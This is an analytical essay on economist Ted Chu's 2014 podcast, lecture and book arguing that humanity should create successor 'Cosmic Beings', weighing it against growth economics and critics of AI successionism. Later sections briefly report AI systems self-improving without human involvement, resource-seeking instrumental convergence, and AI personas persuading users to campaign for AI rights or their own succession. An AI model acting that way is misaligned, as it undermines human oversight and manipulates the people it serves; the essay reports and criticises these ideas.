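# Ted Chu's Talks and Interviews on Cosmic Beings and the Future of AI

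## Ted Chu and the public record of the talks and interviews

Ted Chu is an economist who argues that humanity's purpose is to create the beings that will succeed it. He calls them Cosmic Beings, or CoBe for short, and he made the case at length in his 2014 book, *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential: A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution*. Chu was chief economist of General Motors and later of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. In 2014 he was a professor of economics at New York University Abu Dhabi.

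In spring 2014, Chu presented his case on a podcast and to a small lecture audience. At some point he also presented it on late-night American radio. The podcast and lecture came more than eight years before ChatGPT, so his 2014 remarks about artificial intelligence (AI) concerned a technology that was still largely in the future and were not a response to today's systems.

### Two careers

Chu earned a first degree in economic management from Fudan University in Shanghai in 1986 and a doctorate in economics from Georgetown University in Washington in 1991. He joined the consulting firm Arthur D. Little in 1988 and Decision Focus, a Silicon Valley management science company, in 1992, spent about a year at the World Bank, and joined General Motors in 1996. These dates come from the speaker's biography for *China in the Global Economy*, a talk he gave on 12 May 2010, well before the book. His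 title at General Motors was then senior manager of economic and industry analysis. Later biographies list him as chief economist and director of global industry analysis. He also led the development of an economic model called M3 at General Motors, according to *Ted Chu*, an undated profile from the Millennium Institute, which worked on the model with him and now has him as its chief economic advisor.

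Danaylov (2014), in *Ted Chu on Transhumanism*, posted a biography that describes Chu's independent research on humanity's place in the universe as a "second career", by then fifteen years old. That puts its start at about 1999, when Chu was a corporate economist in the car industry. The biography traces the interest back further, to a doctoral thesis on the production efficiency frontier (the most output a producer can get from given inputs), and lists "posthuman economics" as one of his current fields. Chu founded the CoBe Institute, a Michigan nonprofit named after the Cosmic Being, in 2007, according to the Millennium Institute. He was also a senior scholar at ChangCe, an independent think tank in Beijing.

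### The book and its vocabulary

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman reviewed the book in September 2014 for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. According to Zimmerman (2014), in *Book review*, Chu argues that humankind is a transitional species in a long process of cosmic evolution, and that it can and ought to take part in that process deliberately by making technological successors that vastly surpass it in intelligence. Chu draws on evolutionary theory, the great religious traditions and Friedrich Nietzsche, whose "Overman" was a goal for a Europe that had lost its faith. On this view, human prosperity is good, but mainly as a means of supplying the science, wealth and freedom that the larger project needs.

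Shorter descriptions make the book sound harsher than that. Civilization Emerging's *Human Purpose And Transhuman Potential* and Foreword Reviews' *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*, a listing for the gold award in philosophy that the book won in the 2014 INDIES prizes, both say the human race may be "a means rather than an end". According to Zimmerman, Chu holds that humankind is both an end in itself and a means to a higher end. As ends, people would still have a claim on others once their successors exist, which they would lose if they were only a means. Zimmerman is the better guide here because he was reviewing the argument, while the other two texts are a few lines of summary.

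Other writers also use much of Chu's vocabulary. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans but too different from them to count as human. The Cosmic Being, or CoBe, is Chu's version of the posthuman, far more intelligent than any person and not bound to a biological body. Chu accepted other names for it. "Call them transhumans or cyborgs, but I like to call them" CoBe, he said in the 2014 lecture, as quoted in 33rd Square's *Ted Chu on the Cosmic Goal of Humanity* (2014). Other writers would distinguish these terms. A transhuman is usually a person partway to becoming posthuman, and a cyborg is an organism with machine parts, whereas Chu's lecture was about creating a new species.

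In the podcast interview, Chu discussed the Cosmic Being together with "Religion 2.0", a label for a new version of religion. Danaylov lists the label next to "transcendental ethics" and defines neither. Chu may have meant the view of God in his book. According to Zimmerman, the book treats God as a creative principle at work in cosmic evolution, so that people honour God by becoming creators themselves. This connection is a guess, and Zimmerman does not use the label "Religion 2.0". His own term for the book is "Nietzsche 2.0".

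Some other terms come from the wider debate. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people begin to advance technology faster than people can follow. The precautionary principle is the rule that a risky project should wait until its promoters have answered concerns about its harms; Zimmerman expects some readers to invoke it against Chu. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. AI successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least acceptable. Neither of the last two terms appears in the 2014 accounts of Chu's appearances. "Successionism" fits him only roughly, because he thought successors could be made through biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as robotics and AI.

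### The appearances

Chu's earliest dated appearance is also his longest known. On 19 March 2014 Nikola Danaylov, who runs the website Singularity Weblog, posted a conversation of about 70 minutes with Chu as an episode of the interview series Singularity 1 on 1. *Professor Ted Chu*, a short biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, also directs readers to the series. Danaylov had found Chu's book "absolutely profound", though not an easy or quick read, and thought it one of a kind among the transhumanist works he owned.

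According to Danaylov's list of topics, the conversation began with Chu's life and the history of the book, including the loss of a manuscript in the attacks of September 11, 2001. The two men then discussed how Chu became interested in transhumanism and why setting a higher goal requires philosophy. After trying to define "human" and "transhuman", they discussed the Cosmic Being, evolution, Religion 2.0 and the singularity. They ended with the economic topics of capitalism, technological unemployment (the loss of jobs to machines) and bitcoin.

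Singularity Weblog offers the whole interview as an audio file and a video, which preserve Chu's exact words. The text published with the recordings has much less detail. A list of topics shows that Chu talked about technological unemployment in March 2014, but not whether he expected it soon, feared it, or considered it an acceptable sacrifice.

On 15 April 2014, the technology blog 33rd Square described the lecture as a recent talk about Chu's new book to "a small group", with a three-part video on his YouTube channel. The report covers some of Chu's argument but does not identify the date, place or listeners. Chu opened with economic history. He disputed the futurist Alvin Toffler's claim that information technology was a "Third Wave" after the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and reserved that term for the posthuman transition. He then discussed a new goal for humanity, the creation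 of Cosmic Beings as a continuation of evolution, and a new version of religion.

33rd Square's report contains two direct quotations from Chu: the remark about what to call the successors, and a statement that humanity should aim to justify its existence rather than pursue its own happiness. The rest is paraphrase, and not all of it is of the talk. One paragraph is praise for the book from Lawrence Wollersheim, the director of an organisation called UniverseSpirit. Another, beginning "According to Chu", attributes to him the view that people now know how to create their successors and need to begin at once, which could equally come from the lecture or the book. That claim is strong enough that it needs checking against the video before anyone treats it as something Chu said in the talk.

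The third appearance was on *Coast to Coast AM*, an American overnight radio programme best known for covering the paranormal. In an edition called "Humanity's Evolution", Chu discussed the future of humanity and a coming transhuman era with the host Dave Schrader. Another guest, Eric Altman of the PA Bigfoot Society, gave reports in the first hour, including one about a strange creature in a pond. The programme's guest page, *Ted Chu*, has only a brief summary of the broadcast, which is not enough to reconstruct any argument Chu made on air.

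The date of the broadcast is not established either. The guest page lists Chu as a current professor at New York University in Abu Dhabi, a post he had left by September 2014, which suggests that the broadcast dates from the months around the book's publication. This evidence is weak because the page's wording is almost identical to the biography that Danaylov posted in March 2014. Both probably derive from the same publicity text, which the station could have kept using after Chu changed jobs. The broadcast shares its subject with the other two, and 2014 is a reasonable guess for the year.

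These were modest venues for the audience Chu had in mind. Zimmerman reads the book as in effect an appeal to scientific, industrial and financial elites, because Chu accepts that most people will not adopt transhumanism. Chu also hoped to start high-level conversations between Chinese and Americans, whose countries he thought might hold the key to CoBe. Zimmerman judged him well placed to start them and suggested that the book might affect industry and finance as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) had affected Silicon Valley. A transhumanist podcast and a late-night radio show reach a different public. The small group at the lecture may have been closer to the audience Chu wanted, but its membership is unknown.

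### After 2014

In September 2014 Chu became chief economist of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private business in developing countries. His World Bank staff biography, *Ted Chu*, covers General Motors, Abu Dhabi and New York University but doesn't mention Cosmic Beings or the book. He is the same Ted Chu who wrote the book, since the employers and degrees match across the sources and a Millennium Institute profile lists the corporation, the CoBe Institute and the book together. That profile also lists two positions, presumably later ones, that the World Bank's biography doesn't include, as chief economist of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and as a research scholar at the Luohan Academy in China.

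Chu's only dated piece of writing from these years is an article on economic growth for the World Bank's blog on jobs and development, which the World Economic Forum (2016) republished that April. In it he described the corporation's work on new growth models for governments. The method was to start from observable data such as exports and ask what physical, social and institutional capital would let a country's people realise their potential. Chu based his case on the premises that recessions often create the conditions for spectacular growth and that emerging markets are certain to hold a larger share of the world's human capital. He concluded that "now is the time to invest in this human capital."

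Chu's 2016 article is poor evidence either for or against a change in his thinking since his lecture two years earlier. In the 2014 lecture, by 33rd Square's paraphrase, he described human beings as a bottleneck to economic growth. But that claim concerned a future with smarter-than-human AI or genetically modified superintelligent beings, while the article advised governments about the economies they had, so he could consistently hold both views. He also wrote the article as an official of a development bank, a setting where few economists would raise the idea of other beings succeeding humans.

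The closest thing to a later statement from Chu on the cosmic theme is a sentence in the Millennium Institute's profile, which describes his "deep philosophical passion" for the question of how human development can serve as the frontier of cosmic evolution. The profile is later than the Saudi post, so his interest evidently outlasted the book tour. However, the sentence is in the third person and doesn't give his current answer to the question or mention AI.

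Web searches, one of them in Chinese, found no statement by Chu on AI from after 2014. The searches did not cover conference programmes, news archives or LinkedIn, where he has a profile. The *Ted Chu* page on organism.earth lists one document under his name, but its date has not been established. The searches were perhaps most likely to miss talks in Chinese, given his ties to ChangCe and the Luohan Academy and his hopes for a Chinese audience. Chu may have spoken about AI since 2014, and his views may have changed.

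## Why Chu says humanity should create its successors

Chu's 2014 lecture moved from economic history to a claim about humanity's purpose. His essay for Singularity Weblog, *What Is the Singularity?* (Chu, 2014), made part of the same case two days before the podcast appeared.

### The third wave

According to 33rd Square's paraphrase, Chu used economic indicators to argue against Toffler's "Third Wave." He argued that computers had not transformed the economy as farming and factories had, but had stimulated the industrial revolution enough to prolong it by a few decades. He therefore considered the posthuman transition the real third wave.

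The blog does not name the indicators, but later research gives the claim some support. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as tasks that either people or machines perform, and estimate how that division has changed in the United States since 1950. They treat software and AI as part of the same long process of automation as the combine harvester and the welding robot. They also describe past growth as stable, which is hard to reconcile with a computer revolution on the scale of the industrial one. Toffler could answer that growth was never his only measure. His waves were changes in how people lived and worked, which can be large even if output grows no faster than before.

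A posthuman transition counts as a wave, while computers do not, because it would change the workers themselves, who Chu thought would soon become the problem. Farming and industry changed people's tools but left people much as they were. According to 33rd Square's *A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution* (2014), Chu complained on the podcast that most economists had ignored technology's potential to change human nature.

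### Humans as a bottleneck

"Human beings are becoming a bottleneck of economic growth," Chu said on the podcast. In developing human resources, he added, "we are still at a hunter-gatherer stage", because nobody yet knew how to produce better human beings. That remark suggests improving people, but in the lecture he described the bottleneck in a future of superintelligent beings, which points towards replacing them.

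This example, which is not Chu's, shows how a bottleneck works. Suppose each unit of output needs one unit of a machine task and one unit of a human task. If machines and people can each do 100 units, output is 100. If machine capacity rises to 1,000, output stays at 100 because people can still do only 100 units of their task. An extra machine would then add no output, while an extra worker would add a full unit.

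If machines can also do the human task, splitting the 1,000 units of machine capacity and 100 units of human capacity evenly between the two tasks raises output to 550. With 10,000 units of machine capacity, output would be 5,050, or 5,000 without any human workers.

Jones and Tonetti's history resembles the first half of this illustration. They assume that tasks complement one another, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output. On their estimates, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, US private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) between then and 2023. People got little better at the tasks they kept, which is close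 to Chu's hunter-gatherer remark. The numbers are preliminary, though, and depend on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic".

Their model also suggests that the bottleneck could last a long time. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last human tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of such a task. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

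### Growth without successors

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) studies the second half of the illustration, an economy in which machines can do everything. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit and that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of valuable work. In his model, a type of work is a bottleneck if output can grow indefinitely only if that work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Other work, perhaps literature or hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while the supply of that work stays fixed.

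Restrepo proves that such an economy eventually automates every bottleneck. Suppose that people kept one to themselves. Its supply would stand still while everything else expanded, and sooner or later an extra unit of it would be worth more than the computing power needed to produce it. Some supplementary work may stay in human hands because it never becomes valuable enough to automate. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output Y ends up as

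Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is computing power, H is human labour measured by the computing power it would take to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Human labour now adds to what computers produce and no longer limits it. Since Q grows and H does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Several billion human brains, at up to 10^18 operations a second each, come to less than 10^28. One estimate of the computing power the economy could eventually command is 10^54. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed."

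This supports Chu's view that growth needs a way around human limits, but automating tasks is enough to provide one. The computers in the model are property with no purposes of their own, not successors to humanity. People do not hold back output once automation is complete, either, since output in the illustration is slightly higher with the workers than without them. The economics of growth therefore gives a reason to build machines that make up for a shortage of human labour, but it does not support Chu's case for creating a new species.

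Removing the bottleneck may not benefit workers. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no computing power. In *Discussion*, a reply to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's workers start from partial automation, and doubt that moving from there to full automation would help them. The illustration supports their doubt. If workers and machine capacity are each paid, per unit, what one more unit would add to output, the 100 workers earn the whole output of 100 while they are the bottleneck, but only 50 out of 550 once 1,000 units of machine capacity can also do their task.

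Some human bottlenecks may be harder to remove. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the same framework to physical work and finds that if even one essential physical task resists automation, human labour persists however abundant computing power becomes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the true limit is people's capacity to check what AI agents produce. Unchecked agents generate "counterfeit utility", which looks like value but depletes the capital stock. If that is right, the human bottleneck is useful, and removing it would speed up the production of things that people might not want. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could also limit growth whatever happens to labour, according to Thompson and colleagues, and Cosmic Beings would face the same limit.

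US statistics from late 2026 do not settle the matter. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, an ordinary rate by post-war standards. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, while unit labour costs, the pay per unit of output, fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to official figures reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Labour's share of income is unit labour cost divided by the price of output, so the share fell that quarter unless prices fell at least as fast.

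In the illustration, workers earn a growing share if they are a tightening bottleneck and a falling share if machines take over their tasks. But manufacturing went the other way, with productivity up only 0.3% and unit labour costs up 2.7%. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because the business cycle and the mix of industries also affect them. They also cover only one quarter, which is a very short period for an argument about humanity's successors.

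### A purpose other than happiness

The lecture linked economics and purpose more loosely than a claim that growth requires successors. According to 33rd Square's paraphrase, Chu said that a new goal for humanity had held little appeal while the global economy was doing well. Now that technology was making workers obsolete and the economy was doing less well, he said, the time was right to ask what humanity was for. That explains why people might listen to Chu in 2014, but it does not show that his answer is correct. The need for prosperity could hardly be the reason for creating Cosmic Beings, because his book values prosperity largely as a means of creating them.

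The question is fair, and Restrepo reaches it from the other direction. He writes that work has given people the sense that others would miss them, and that AGI would cut that connection. In his chapter, he suggests ways to share the income, such as treating computing power as a public resource, but no way to restore the sense of being needed.

Chu said humanity should aim "to really justify human existence" by finding its "position and responsibilities in the universe", rather than aim at its own happiness. In his essay, he rejected happiness as the goal because he thought maximising it was unattainable and ran against the universe's "will" (the quotation marks are his) that humans complete their "transitory role".

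The first reason is weak. More happiness is worth having even if nobody reaches the maximum, and Chu's own goal may also be unattainable. According to Zimmerman, Chu admits in the book that there is no guarantee humankind can create Cosmic Beings. Chu's argument rests mainly on the second reason, which depends on what a universe could will.

Chu seems to have been gentler about happiness in the book than in the lecture. The book's publicity text, *About the Book* (2014), calls the pursuit of happiness appropriate and noble, but not humanity's "ultimate purpose". In the lecture, he probably meant that happiness should not come first, and put it bluntly.

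### Evolution, religion and the Overman

Chu described creating Cosmic Beings as a continuation of evolution, which he called the most important idea in history, according to 33rd Square. In the essay, he argued that evolution has accelerated from the beginning, first in nature and then in culture, and that "conscious evolution", in which people choose the direction, would continue the trend. He wanted this long history to make the posthuman future less frightening. This continuity is slightly at odds with the lecture, in which he presented the posthuman wave as a break that even computers did not bring about. His podcast remark about evolutionary history, that "nothing is so smooth", suggests he would reconcile the two by saying that evolution does accelerate over very long periods, but in sudden jumps.

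Chu's case is partly religious. He wrote that science has made a literal reading of scripture untenable, but that the secular world also threw out "the ancient wisdom of transcendental faith" and was left with human well-being as its only goal. He found the idea of the singularity no better, because it describes what technology may do without giving anyone a reason to want it. The essay ends with "We need a weapon, but a flag is more important," and the flag was presumably meant to be Religion 2.0.

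According to Zimmerman's review, Chu's book goes back to the Axial Age, the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the period from 800 to 200 BC, when many of the great spiritual traditions arose. Chu reads Taoism and Christianity as traditions that can support the dangerous venture of surpassing ourselves. In the book, God is a creative principle, and people can honour God by creating minds free of human genetic limits. Chinese tradition also restrains the venture, because it recognizes human limitations and resists change.

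Zimmerman sees this breadth as a strategy. Many transhumanists are libertarians and atheists, and Chu wanted a larger audience, so he drew on Mao Zedong and Ronald Reagan as well as scripture. One difficulty with the theology is that a creative principle, unlike the God of the Bible, cannot tell people what to do. It is also unclear why honouring creativity should require a new species in particular, since people who write music or raise children are creators too.

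Nietzsche explains why people need a goal at all, which the religious argument does not. He saw goals as the perspectives people need to organise their lives, and Zimmerman thinks it is no coincidence that the longest chapter of Chu's book is about perspectives and how to posit them. Nietzsche contrasted the Overman with the "last man", who is content with material comfort and longs for nothing beyond himself. Chu is a chief economist, and maximising utility, the measure of satisfied wants, is the working assumption of his profession. Yet he thinks that a society devoted to it has settled for the last man's life.

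Zimmerman says students of Nietzsche would object that Chu leans too heavily on the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, where humankind is something to overcome, even though Zarathustra changes his account of the Overman later in the work. Zimmerman thinks this matters less because Chu uses the Overman as an inspiration rather than a literal target.

A deeper difference is over what people should be faithful to. Zarathustra tells his listeners to remain "faithful to the Earth", and by extension to the body. Chu asks for faithfulness to cosmic creativity, and regards the body as fragile and as the source of the craving and aggression behind much suffering. Zarathustra is warning against people who preach otherworldly hopes, and Nietzsche might well have counted a bodiless successor among the stars as one of those hopes.

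### From "is" to "ought"

In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers move from what is the case to what people ought to do without explaining how one follows from the other. The same complaint could be made about two of Chu's arguments. His premise that human labour limits growth is a reason to remove the limit only if people should want the growth. He also argues from the premise that evolution has produced ever more complex minds, which supports producing the next one only if people ought to continue what evolution has been doing.

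That second assumption is hard to defend. Evolution also produced parasites and the extinction of most species that have ever lived, and nobody has a duty to continue those. Counting only the creative side of the process requires a judgement about which parts are good, and that judgement does not come from the history of evolution. The idea of "continuing evolution" is also too broad to guide anyone. If human culture is part of evolution, as Chu holds, then a decision by humanity to remain as it is would be part of evolution too.

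Chu had better replies than his phrase about the "will" of the universe. One is that his opponents face the same gap, since no fact about human beings proves that their happiness is the highest goal. Anyone who assumes it is has brought in a value, as Chu did. He insisted in the essay that science is not value-free. He also treated the long history of acceleration and the desirability of the posthuman future as separate points, which suggests he did not think the first proved the second.

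Another reply draws on the book's Nietzschean idea that people posit their own goals. On this view, humanity chooses whether to create Cosmic Beings, and evolution only shows that the choice is open and provides its context. Chu's cautions, as Zimmerman reports them, fit this version of the argument much better than one based on a cosmic will. Chu admits that the project may fail and that transhumanists may be wrong to think it consistent with cosmic evolution. He therefore warns against describing Cosmic Beings as a preordained destiny, the kind of language that twentieth-century totalitarian movements used to justify terrible deeds. Someone who believed that a cosmic will required their creation would have little reason to give this warning.

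The reply weakens Chu's conclusion. He wrote that making the posthuman future happen "should be our mission", but a goal that people set binds only those who adopt it, and Zimmerman notes that Chu expected most people to decline. Someone who would rather see humanity flourish as it is has made no mistake about evolution or economics. Chu would have to persuade that person that this is the life of the last man, and people who find their lives worth living have good grounds to disagree.

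## What the successors would be and what happens to humans

In 33rd Square's reports, the Cosmic Beings could be AI systems or genetically modified beings, and Chu seemed to envision improving people as well as replacing them.

### Enhanced people or separate beings

The book presents the successors both as something humans would become and as something they would make. The promise of "the liberation from the constraints of our biological form", quoted in *About the Book*, sounds like something that would happen to people themselves. But in a passage quoted in a 2014 review from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Chu calls the Cosmic Being "the last great invention that humans will ever need to make". It would be autonomous and adaptive, with "a will to continuously evolve". The reviewer takes Chu to mean that humanity should pass the baton to artificial intelligences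 and synthetic life forms, and adds that this would not mean discarding humanity.

The difference matters a great deal to anyone alive at the time. An enhanced person or a cyborg is presumably the same person as before, with new abilities. A genetically modified child is a new person but still has parents. An AI system built from scratch need not have a personal tie to anyone.

The IEET reviewer, who otherwise admired the book, thought Chu separated humans from posthumans too sharply. The reviewer expected people and technology to blend until nobody could tell them apart, so that "the post-humans will be ourselves". That would remove the problem, but it is a forecast, and AI has not developed that way so far. Today's leading systems run in data centres and remain separate from the people who use them.

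### The obsolescence problem

33rd Square also attributes to Chu the practical argument that people need to create their successors now to prevent "technological obsolescence". Otherwise, according to this account, the human role in the economy will shrink as more efficient devices and autonomous entities take over. The paragraph containing this argument could describe either the lecture or the book.

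If humans become the successors, their share of production could rise. Suppose machines can do every task, and people supply 100 units of productive capacity while machines supply 1,000. People then contribute about 9% of the total. If enhancement makes them ten times as productive, they contribute 1,000 units out of 2,000, or half.

Now suppose people stay as they are and build separate successors with 1,000 units of capacity. Humans still contribute 100 units, but the total is 2,100, so their share is less than 5%. Because these successors are themselves efficient autonomous entities, creating them to prevent human obsolescence would instead hasten it.

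Enhancement may not solve the problem for long either. If the machines in the example improved tenfold, to 10,000 units, the enhanced people would be back at 9%. They would have to keep improving as fast as the machines, and after enough rounds it might be hard to say what was still human about them. Chu expected most people to decline enhancement, and they would have to compete with enhanced people as well as machines.

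Chu may have meant something more about purpose than economics. Parents don't become obsolete when their children overtake them, and he could say that humanity would have done its job by producing Cosmic Beings. That is reasonable as a view of purpose, but it doesn't help workers who are losing their place in the economy, and the blog's paraphrase is explicitly about the economy.

### Whether successors are possible

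In 2014 Zimmerman expected some readers to dismiss the Cosmic Being because they saw "scant possibility" of creating artificial intelligence at all. He thought nobody could tell yet, but that people would have a much better idea within about 25 years.

According to the IEET review, Chu took technical feasibility as given. He argued that if mindless evolution could produce conscious minds and geniuses like Einstein, doing the same with AI was "certainly technically possible". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence needs a miracle. It doesn't show that people will succeed, or how soon, so it is compatible with the possibility, acknowledged in the book, that humanity might try to create Cosmic Beings and fail.

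The doubt about AI has not lasted 25 years. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the disarray this caused among mathematicians and reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on development. Amodei worried that AI could be close to building more powerful versions of itself without human involvement.

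Self-improvement of that kind would be a large step towards what Chu described, but it would not show whether such a system had experiences, or a will of its own rather than goals it acquired in training. A proof in number theory is no evidence on either point. Progress in AI also does not show that biotechnology can produce the genetically modified successors he had in mind as well.

### Consent and precaution

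Zimmerman expected other readers to reject the project unless billions of people gave informed consent, because it could change their lives dramatically and perhaps for the worse, at least for a time. His review gives no direct reply from Chu, but he compares the upheaval with the Industrial Revolution and remarks that economists expect "creative destruction" from any significant innovation. A defender of Chu could add that nobody sought the world's consent for the steam engine.

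But the builders of steam engines were not trying to replace humanity, and later generations could regulate the factories. People might be unable to regulate beings that vastly surpassed them. Chu's book makes the problem worse. In passages that the IEET review quotes, he calls it a blessing that no "world government" is on the horizon and puts his hopes in "a few people" with enthusiasm and a tolerance for risk. He even writes that "we badly need" religious zealots, political fanatics and scientific cranks, despite the risk of serious damage. It is hard to see how a few enthusiasts could take that risk on everyone's behalf and still treat humankind as an end in itself, as Chu says it is.

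Consent is easier to obtain for enhancement because each adult can accept or refuse it, although those who refuse still have to live with the results.

According to Zimmerman, Chu answered the demand for precaution by pointing out that many of the most beneficial technologies would never have existed if the precautionary principle had been in force for the past 150 years. This is a fair criticism of the principle as a general rule, but a weak defence of this project. People survived the mistakes they made with those technologies and could correct them, whereas a failed attempt to replace humanity might leave nobody to learn from it.

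He also argued that staying put is dangerous. A meteor could wipe out self-conscious life, and if such life is rare, its loss would be a cosmic tragedy. But natural disasters are a poor reason to hurry. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that most of the extinction risk today seems to come from advanced technology, not from asteroids or volcanoes. The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century. Torres is sceptical of such forecasts, but anyone who thinks the risk is even a small fraction of that has a reason to delay.

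As quoted in the IEET review, Chu expects "calamities" as well as magnificent advances and wants conscious evolution to follow the strategy of natural evolution, "only with more intensity". He also describes natural selection as "exuberant creation and ruthless elimination". Evolution can continue through such elimination because there are many species. Humanity is only one species, and if it died out before its successors were ready, the universe would have neither humans nor their successors.

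### What would make a successor good enough

Chu's quoted definition of a Cosmic Being mostly lists abilities: adapting, evolving and extending the frontier of evolution across the universe. An AI could have these abilities and still be an heir most people would think dreadful. One example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have good reason to improve itself and to spread through space in search of metal.

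Chu would surely have rejected it. His reviewers describe beings that are sentient and creative, and he expected them to escape the craving and aggression that he blamed on the organic body. But the "instrumental convergence thesis", which Torres summarises, holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek resources and protect themselves. If so, a machine without craving or anger could still take what people need to live.

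*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers more demanding tests, including consciousness, the existence of distinct individuals, and an interest in art, science and philosophy. Some of these would not indicate an AI's character, since even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to build better machines. An interest in art is more informative because not every goal would lead to it. Consciousness may matter most, but it is the hardest to check because there is no agreed test for it in machines.

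Chu in effect appealed to elites to apply the tests, and they would be judging on behalf of people who had not chosen them. The candidates might also influence the verdict, since an AI intelligent enough to be a plausible successor would probably be good at arguing that it deserved to be one. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay against the idea that AI should replace humanity, warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy.

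### The "Worthy Successor"

The best-known current attempt to find a standard comes from Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series called "Worthy Successor" about the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

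Faggella's argument there began with consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value. He compared it to a flame that may be the rarest thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience bliss that people cannot imagine. He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with a morality tied forever to "23 chromosomes".

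Chu and Faggella both take a cosmic view, but Chu centres his on the continuation of evolution, while Faggella centres his on consciousness and moral value, which gives him at least the outline of a standard. There is no known link between the two men, or between Chu and the symposium, but the idea was in circulation. Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution" at a birthday party in 2015, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

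Chu is uncertain what kind of beings the successors would be, and views at the symposium varied too. A biologist told Samuel he wanted people to merge with AI, though only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so something of the human spirit would live on. Few people, though, would accept the preservation of human writing as a substitute for being alive.

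It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. Samuel reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy, and calls the view highly influential. Those who attended did not necessarily agree with it, although Faggella said most of the room disagreed with a speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks the believers are few but hold positions "of great influence".

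### The critics

Samuel's own objection applies to Chu as much as to Faggella. When successionists say that AI would be more valuable than humanity, she asks, "more valuable to whom?" She thinks things are always valuable to someone, never from a cosmic vantage point. A successionist can reply that conscious successors would value their own lives. That is a reason to treat them well once they exist, but not a reason for people to make way for them.

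Torres shows that what counts as human extinction depends on how "humanity" is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, an AI that killed every member of *Homo sapiens* and took their place would not have caused human extinction, because an intelligent being from Earth would remain. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen even if one of them is working to replace the human species. The assurance that Chu's project would not "discard" humanity because "spiritual descendants" would take over has the same weakness, since it could hold even if the human species died out.

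Torres also distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Some philosophers think only the process of going extinct can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. In their view, humanity would do nothing wrong if everyone freely stopped having children. Others think extinction also brings further losses, such as the end of art, science and all future happiness. Chu's remark about a cosmic tragedy puts him closer to the second group. But if self-conscious life is what must survive, Cosmic Beings could prevent most of the loss, and the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would matter mainly because of how it happened. Chu could then accept a gentle, voluntary succession and still condemn a violent one. This is an inference from his argument, and Torres does not discuss him.

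*The Memetics of AI Successionism* is mainly about why such ideas spread. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good, and believing that replacement by AI would be noble or inevitable relieves this tension. This explanation is plausible for some AI developers but fits Chu poorly, since he came to the subject as a corporate economist. Even if it fit him, it would not refute him, because people can believe true things for comforting reasons. One reader complained in the comments that somebody could write much the same essay about believers in AI safety.

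The essay's appendix contains a stronger objection to Chu's case. It distinguishes the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable from the much stronger claim that the succession people are likely to get would be good. Chu's philosophy supports at most the first claim, but the call to begin now needs something like the second. The essay recommends that humanity become much wiser before deciding. It argues that even unanimous agreement today might not be enough, because people now alive have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come after them.

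### Keeping control

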